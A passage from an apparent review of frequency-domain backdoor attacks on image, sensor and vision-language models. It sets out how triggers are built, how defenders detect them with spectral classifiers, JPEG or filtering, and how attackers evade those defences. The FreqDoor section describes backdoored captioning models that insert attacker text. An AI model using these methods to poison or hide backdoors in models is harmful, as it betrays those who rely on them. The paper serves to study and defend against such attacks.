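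Li and colleagues also compared their method with five existing defences, apparently using only the pulse trigger, so the comparison doesn't show how those defences would handle a spectral one. The group overlaps with the one that designed Spatialspectral-Backdoor, but here they were presenting a defence and stood to benefit if the attack failed.

The main obstacle to using this method is that the defender needs recordings that contain the trigger and must know the attacker's target label, because every Shapley value depends on measurements of the ASR. A user who downloaded the model has no such recordings, and one who trained on poisoned data must first work out which recordings carry the trigger. A defender who already had these recordings could also try fine-tuning the model on them with correct labels, a simpler repair that Li and colleagues don't report testing.

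## How has the same contest gone in image models, and how far does the comparison hold?

In image classification, attackers and defenders have been adapting to each other's work on frequency triggers since 2021. Defenders learned to recognise the high-frequency traces of early triggers, and attackers responded with smoother patterns, lower frequencies and content copied from real images. Some of this applies to sensor data, but the first image detector relied on a regularity that sensor data only partly share.

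An image has frequencies in two directions. The gradual change of colour across a sky is a low frequency, while sharp edges and fine textures contain high ones. Many of the papers use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which works much like the DFT but writes the image as a sum of cosine patterns with real coefficients. They usually report a trigger's size as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the mean squared change of the pixels (MSE) with the largest possible pixel value:

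$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. Pixels typically change by 2.6 of the 255 brightness levels at 40 decibels (dB), by 8 at 30 dB, and by about 26 at 20 dB.

### High-frequency traces and the first detector

Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, compared the average spectrum of clean images with the spectra of images carrying eight published triggers. The spectrum of natural images falls roughly as $1/f^2$, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. All eight triggers added clear high-frequency energy, for different reasons. A small patch, like the sticker on the stop sign in *BadNets*, has sharp edges. Blending a second picture into the image makes neighbouring pixels less alike. A generative network leaves high-frequency traces when it enlarges a coarse internal picture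 to full size.

Zeng and colleagues then trained a classifier on the DCTs of images to separate clean from triggered ones. They used no examples of real attacks, and instead made the suspicious half of the training data by altering clean images with random rectangles, noise, shadows and faint blends. The detector caught 98.5% of triggered images on average. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, a detector trained on raw pixels caught between 0% and 72%, depending on the trigger.

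The paper doesn't list false alarms, but they follow from its other figures. Half of the test images were clean, so the share of clean images that the detector wrongly flagged is

$$1-(2\times\text{accuracy}-\text{detection rate})$$

The table applies this to the paper's detectors. GTSRB and TSRD are sets of German and Chinese traffic signs, and PubFig contains faces. "Tuned" means the defender adjusted the detector with 100 clean images from the new dataset and 100 altered copies. The ranges cover the different triggers, and the false-alarm rates are typical values across them.

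| Trained on | Tested on | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 91–100% | 2% |
| GTSRB | GTSRB | 93–100% | 12% |
| PubFig | PubFig | 97–100% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 96–100% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, tuned | GTSRB | 46–100% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | TSRD | 86–100% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10, tuned | TSRD | 84–100% | 25% |
| GTSRB | TSRD | 87–100% | 71% |
| GTSRB, tuned | TSRD | 87–100% | 33% |

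The detector worked well on the kind of images it was trained on, but without tuning it flagged most clean images from a new dataset. Its false-alarm rate was 71% even when the change was only from German to Chinese traffic signs. Tuning helped, but a false-alarm rate of 17% is still high for cleaning a training set. If 5% of the images were poisoned and the detector caught them all, about three quarters of the images it flagged would be clean.

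### Smooth triggers

In the same paper, Zeng and colleagues designed a trigger that avoids the traces. Blurring a random patch or a natural picture worked poorly, with an average ASR of 75.5% and a clean accuracy of 76.3%, so they started from a blank pattern and an ordinary trained classifier. For each image, they computed the change that would push the classifier towards the target class, passed it through a low-pass filter and added the result to the pattern. They repeated this until the pattern misled the classifier often enough, then used it to poison 10% of a training set. The ASR was 97.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.5% to 84.5%.

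Zeng and colleagues then retrained the detector on images with the smooth trigger. It detected that trigger with 82% accuracy and caught 89% of images with other low-pass-filtered triggers. Rejecting the flagged images cut the smooth trigger's ASR to 20%. However, this defender could train on the attacker's own trigger. When Zeng and colleagues retrained the detector on a simpler blurred trigger instead, it detected that one but missed the others, including the smooth trigger.

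Smoothing the triggers' frequency spectrum also had a drawback. Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, describe the smooth triggers as visible in the image.

### Sensitive frequencies and JPEG compression

Hammoud and Ghanem chose their frequencies with a heatmap, as FreqBack later did for time series. They computed the heatmap for a clean classifier and selected the frequencies that raised its error rate most. In every poisoned image, they replaced the DFT coefficients at those frequencies with fixed values. This resembles Professor X's blending with the weight $\alpha$ set to 1, except that it fixes the phase as well as the amplitude. The original coefficients differ between images, so the visible change does too.

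Their comparison of frequency choices is more decisive than FreqBack's. These are the results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

| Frequencies changed | PSNR | ASR, 1% poisoned | ASR, 2% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | about 47 dB | 87.7% | 98.0% |
| Random, first set | 47.6 dB | 53.9% | 60.5% |
| Random, second set | 46.6 dB | 56.9% | 66.1% |
| Least sensitive, small change | 51.2 dB | 22.6% | 56.0% |
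| Least sensitive, large change | 31.2 dB | 0.3% | 92.8% |

With triggers of nearly the same size, the heatmap raised the ASR by more than 30 points over random selection. In FreqBack, the heatmap term added 0.6 points, probably because FreqBack also shapes its triggers with the model's gradients and trains on 50% backdoor data, leaving little for the heatmap to improve. Hammoud and Ghanem use constants for their triggers and poison far fewer examples. The last row of the table shows that a large enough change can work even at insensitive frequencies, though the jump from 0.3% to 92.8% suggests that results near the threshold are unstable.

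Hammoud and Ghanem also proposed two defences that alter the spectrum of incoming images. One is JPEG compression, which computes the DCT of small blocks and rounds the coefficients, usually more coarsely at high frequencies. The other passes each image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input. Both almost completely disabled the backdoor on CIFAR-10.

An attacker who controls training can prepare for image compression or reconstruction by training on compressed or reconstructed copies of the poisoned images. The attack success rate (ASR) then stayed above 80% even under compression strong enough to lower the classifier's accuracy by 10 points. This preparation requires more poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, training on JPEG copies lowered the ASR on uncompressed images from 72% to 18% at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, but only from 99% to 96% at a rate of 1%.

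A heatmap may also help the defender. Hammoud and Ghanem found that a backdoor at random frequencies left spots of high sensitivity at those frequencies, and that a backdoor at the frequencies the model was least sensitive to made it far more sensitive to them. A backdoor at frequencies the model was already sensitive to changed the heatmap less. Someone who downloads a model could look for such spots, but would need to know what a clean model's heatmap looks like.

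### FTrojan and FIBA

*An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) introduced FTrojan, which makes its trigger without using a model. The attacker separates brightness from colour, because people are less likely to notice small changes in colour. The attacker then divides the colour channels into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and adds a fixed amount to two DCT coefficients in each block, one at a middle frequency and one at the highest. Because the DCT is linear, this is the same as adding one fixed pattern of pixels to every image.

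At a poisoning rate of 5%, the ASR averaged 99.7% over five datasets, and clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The paper's headline figure of 98.78% is the average over all variants of the attack. The PSNR was about 41 dB on the two datasets where the paper reports it.

Neural Cleanse didn't flag the FTrojan models, and STRIP missed 98% of triggered images on GTSRB and 77% on CIFAR-10. STRIP blends two images, which probably made the trigger too weak for the model to respond to, since FTrojan works only above a certain magnitude. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the misses to the dramatic change blending makes to the spectrum, but a fixed pattern remains in a blend, at most with reduced strength. Blending might likewise weaken a fixed 40 Hz sinusoid in a sensor signal enough for it to evade STRIP.

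FIBA, another attack from 2022, was designed for medical images and blends the low-frequency amplitudes of a trigger image into other images. It is the closest early counterpart of Professor X.

### Blurring and the move to low frequencies

Wang and colleagues set FTrojan's magnitude partly with filters in mind, but FTrojan proved fragile in a later test. In *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) restricted their trigger to three coefficients in the lowest 18% of the DCT spectrum. They searched for it by proposing random coefficients and changes, briefly training a stand-in classifier on images poisoned with them, and keeping the candidate that best combined effectiveness with small size. The attacker needs no access to the victim's model.

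Qiao and colleagues then processed the test images with common filters before classifying them. They included a version of their attack whose search could use the whole spectrum. The table shows ASRs on CIFAR-10, and its last column shows the range of clean accuracy for the four backdoored models.

| Processing | *BadNets* patch | FTrojan | Low frequencies only | Whole spectrum | Clean accuracy |
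|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 91–93% |
| Gaussian blur, 3×3 pixels | 15.1% | 6.5% | 98.5% | 7.8% | 66–72% |
| Wiener filter, 3×3 pixels | 96.0% | 10.5% | 98.2% | 6.9% | 69–72% |
| BM3D denoising, weak setting | 98.4% | 15.8% | 99.1% | 13.6% | 87–88% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 97.9% | 9.4% | 89.8% | 9.5% | 83–89% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 92.6% | 8.6% | 75.9% | 8.5% | 76–80% |

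The two versions of the low-frequency attack use the same search and settings and differ only in the frequencies they may change, so the large gap between their results is good evidence that the frequency band determines whether the trigger survives. JPEG compression is also a simple defence against FTrojan. At quality 90, it lowered the attack's ASR from 99.8% to 9.4% and the model's accuracy by 3.3 points. JPEG files often store colour at half the resolution, which removes the highest colour frequencies, so FTrojan's use of colour to hide the trigger from people probably makes the trigger easier to erase.

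The low-frequency trigger was also small, with a PSNR of 44 dB on CIFAR-10. A low-frequency trigger can be inconspicuous if the attacker changes only a few coefficients by small amounts.

Qiao and colleagues write that frequency inspection can't detect their attack, but their evidence is weak. They averaged the spectra of 10,000 clean and 10,000 poisoned images and compared the plots by eye. A trained detector or a statistical test could find differences that aren't visible in a plot.

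### Stealth in pixels and spectra

Two later attacks targeted a trained detector like the one Zeng and colleagues built. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2024) first inserts fine detail from a trigger picture, such as a dog's ear, into a clean image. It then takes the DFT of the result, keeps its phases and replaces its amplitudes with those of the clean image. A detector that looks only at DFT amplitudes would find nothing at this stage, because the trigger is entirely in the phases.

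The next step is meant to hide the trigger from the DCT as well. It applies the DCT twice, mixes the result with the clean image's at each level, and transforms back. Gao and colleagues note that mixing after a single DCT would be the same as mixing the pixels directly, and use two to achieve a deeper fusion. But two linear steps are still linear. If $P$ is the triggered image, $x$ the clean one and $\lambda$ the mixing weight, the result is

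$$\lambda\big(\lambda P+(1-\lambda)x\big)+(1-\lambda)x=\lambda^2P+(1-\lambda^2)x$$

With their setting of $\lambda=0.7$, this is an ordinary blend of 49% triggered image and 51% clean image. The step makes the trigger about half as strong, which helps hide it, but the DCT contributes nothing. Finally, the attacker masks random parts of the trigger, using a weaker version for training and a stronger one for the attack. The ASR was 99% or higher on four datasets and three classifiers.

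In *3S-Attack*, Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2025) use features of the target class as the trigger. They train their own classifier and find the regions of a target-class image that most influence its decision. They then select the DCT coefficients that barely change when they keep only those regions. In the poisoned images, they move these coefficients towards their values in the target-class image while limiting how much any pixel changes. Their approach is close to Professor X's, but they mislabel the poisoned images. The ASR ranged from 89% to 97% across five datasets.

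Both papers tested detectors modelled on Zeng and colleagues' detector. The table shows the detection rates they report. WaNet is an attack that slightly warps the image.

| Attack | Gao and colleagues | Yin and colleagues, GTSRB | Yin and colleagues, animal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 91.7% | 100% | 99.1% |
| WaNet | 69.0% | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| FIBA | 58.2% | 99.98% | 98.8% |
| Dual stealthy backdoor | 49.96% | – | – |
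| 3S-attack | – | 1.5% | 1.0% |

On GTSRB, the detector flagged 1.5% of 3S-attack's triggered images, the same rate as for clean images. Gao and colleagues treat a detection rate of 49.96% as successful evasion, but they don't report how often the detector flagged clean images. If it flagged half of those too, the attack evaded it completely. If it flagged only 2% of them, it caught half of the triggered images with few false alarms, which would be a serious weakness in the attack.

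The two papers, which share an author, also disagree sharply about FIBA. A likely reason is that they tested triggers of very different strengths. FIBA's PSNR on GTSRB was 30.2 dB for Gao and colleagues but 14.6 dB for Yin and colleagues, a 36-fold difference in squared error. But WaNet's PSNR was almost the same in both papers, so the detectors must have differed too. It is therefore hard to judge an attack from a single detection rate without knowing the trigger's strength and the detector's false-alarm rate.

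3S-attack remained vulnerable to defences that examine the model. Yin and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse found the target class on GTSRB but not on the animal photographs, where the anomaly index was 1.73, below the threshold of 2. Activation clustering detected the attack on both datasets. This method groups each class's images by the model's internal features and flags a class that splits into two distinct groups. Liu and colleagues didn't test activation clustering on Professor X. Because their poisoned recordings have correct labels, the groups might be less distinct than in 3S-attack.

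### Shifting the phase

An attacker can also shift phases without changing the amplitudes. *Phase Shift-Based Covert Backdoor Attack Strategy in Deep Neural Networks* describes an attack that does this at selected frequencies in the colour channels and discards poisoned images that look too different from the originals. The attack achieved an ASR of 99% on traffic signs with 2% of the training images poisoned.

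Shifting a coefficient's phase by an angle $\varphi$ changes it by

$$\big|X_k e^{i\varphi}-X_k\big|=2\,|X_k|\,\big|\sin(\varphi/2)\big|$$

so the change is small wherever the image has little energy. The power at each frequency stays the same, apart from any rounding or clipping of the pixels, and a detector that measures power can't see the shift. The defences named in the paper's abstract include Neural Cleanse and STRIP but no frequency-based detector, and the paper recommends developing one.

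### FreqDoor's trade-off between success and image quality

Recent work extends frequency triggers to models that describe pictures or answer questions about them. *FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) blends selected amplitudes of a trigger picture into other images and keeps those images' phases. The backdoored model then inserts the attacker's text into an otherwise sensible answer. The attack poisoned about 40% of the training pairs. The ASR was 98% to 100% for three models on one captioning dataset, but 55% to 89% on a more varied one.

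Prodhan and colleagues measured how success depends on the strength of the trigger. They kept the backdoored models fixed and varied the weight of the trigger picture's amplitudes at test time:

| Weight of trigger picture | PSNR | ASR, BLIP-2 | ASR, InstructBLIP | ASR, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 dB | 24.4% | 31.6% | 20.4% |
| 15% (default) | 28 dB | 89.6% | 84.4% | 46.8% |
| 25% | 24 dB | 99.2% | 94.0% | 55.2% |
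| 35% | 21 dB | 99.2% | 92.0% | 54.0% |

Going from 5% to 15% greatly increases success, while going beyond 25% only damages the picture. Prodhan and colleagues call the trigger imperceptible, but at the default setting it typically changes pixels by about 10 brightness levels, compared with 2.3 for FTrojan on CIFAR-10.

Prodhan and colleagues also restricted the trigger to one band at a time. Low frequencies alone gave an ASR of 50% to 56%, while middle or high frequencies alone gave at most 4%. They didn't retrain the models for each band, so these results don't show that such models can't learn high-frequency triggers. The low-frequency trigger also had about 70 times the energy of the high-frequency one (a PSNR of 29 dB versus 48 dB), because blending changes large amplitudes most, and in natural images those are at low frequencies.

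JPEG compression and blurring both weakened FreqDoor. On the first captioning dataset, its ASR was 53% to 64% after compression. After blurring, it was 76% for InstructBLIP but only 9% for LLaVA. STRIP separated triggered from clean images fairly well for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, with scores of 0.87 and 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Blending amplitudes is therefore not enough to evade STRIP, although Professor X evaded it on EEG. FreqDoor evaded the spectral signature method on two of the three models, though that method doesn't examine the image's frequencies.

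### Do sensors have a common spectrum?

The spectrum of natural images falls roughly as $1/f^2$. A curve of this form keeps its shape when all frequencies are doubled or halved, and only its height changes, so reducing a photograph to half its size should leave a spectrum of roughly the same shape. This helps explain why Zeng and colleagues found high-frequency traces at several resolutions, though they still trained separate detectors for small and large images.

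Many sensor signals also weaken towards high frequencies, but they have features at fixed frequencies in hertz. The EEG peak near 10 Hz lies a tenth of the way up the spectrum at a sampling rate of 200 Hz and two fifths of the way up at 50 Hz. Mains hum also moves, or folds to another frequency if the software downsamples without a filter. A detector that treats the spectrum as a picture would have to relearn the positions of these features whenever the sampling rate changed.

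Clean sensor data can also contain the spectral traces that exposed early image triggers. When a household device switches on, its power use jumps, and the jump spreads energy across the spectrum, as the edge of a white square does in an image. A detector trained on smooth wrist movements could mistake that jump for a trigger.

A frequency detector would likely transfer worse between sensors than between image datasets, though this is inferred rather than measured. The image results still suggest caution, since false alarms reached 63% to 76% even between sets of ordinary pictures. A defender with one device and a fixed sampling rate may have an easier task, because their clean recordings could resemble each other more than photographs do, and a detector trained only for that device wouldn't need to transfer.

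The training recipe should carry over. A defender could alter clean recordings with random pulses, noise and blends, and train a classifier on the spectra. The classifier would probably find crude pulses, but the result for 3S-attack suggests it could miss Professor X. Nobody seems to have tried such a detector on sensor data.

### Filtering costs less for many sensors

Qiao and colleagues' blur removed high-frequency triggers but lowered the image classifiers' clean accuracy by 20 to 26 points. In the Professor X paper, Liu and colleagues used a filter that removed everything above 30 Hz. It lowered the emotion classifier's accuracy by 7 points and left accuracy almost unchanged on the other two EEG tasks. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Qiao and colleagues filtered only the test images, while Liu and colleagues also filtered the training data, which lets the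 classifier adapt. The EEG classifiers were also much less accurate before filtering.

Attacks on images and sensor data probably do differ in practice. Band filtering is routine for EEG and many other signals, so an attacker targeting sensor data has to expect it, while one targeting images can hope that they won't be blurred.

In both fields, a trigger survived filtering only if enough of it lay inside the band that the filter passed, but the exact bands for images don't apply to time series. Low frequencies in an image represent broad shapes, whereas in an EEG they can represent slow drift that the user routinely removes.

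### Dataset size and the number of poisoned examples

Poisoning rates look much lower in image attacks than in time-series attacks, but the number of poisoned examples can be similar. Hammoud and Ghanem's attack reached an ASR of 71% on GTSRB with 0.1% of the training set poisoned, or 39 images. At 0.2%, or 100 images, it reached 72% on CIFAR-10 and 93% on CIFAR-100. FreqBack poisoned 50% of its smallest training set, or 110 recordings. These are different attacks on different models, so the similarity doesn't show that time-series models need as many poisoned examples as image models.

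Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed to attack language models is nearly constant, but this doesn't seem to hold across these image datasets. If Hammoud and Ghanem used the full ImageNet training set of 1.28 million images, their attack failed there with about 6,400 poisoned images and reached 88% success with about 12,800.

Small datasets are a clearer handicap for the defender. Zeng and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 detector on 50,000 clean images and as many altered copies, and used another 100 clean images to tune it to a new dataset. Setting aside 100 known-clean recordings from RacketSports would use up 41% of its training set. Extra windows cut from long recordings help less than the same number of independent recordings would, because windows from the same person resemble each other. The dataset sizes are known, but their effect on a frequency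 detector for sensor data is again an inference.

### Phases and human eyes

Phase triggers may transfer poorly from images to sensor data. In an image, edges line up the phases of many frequencies, and the edges of coloured areas usually coincide with edges in brightness. A model might recognise a phase shift by the way it disturbs these relations. In Gaussian white noise, every phase is equally likely and independent of the others. Shifting the phase at 40 Hz by a fixed angle would leave the statistics of the windows unchanged, so no model could learn the shift as a trigger. Real sensor signals lie between these two cases. An EEG spike or a footstep lines up phases, and in a recording with several channels, the phase in one can be compared with the phase in another.

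Image attackers also design their triggers around human vision. FTrojan, for example, hides its pattern in the colour channels, where people tend to overlook changes. Sensor readings have no such channels, so high image-quality scores don't indicate how well the same method would hide a trigger in a waveform.
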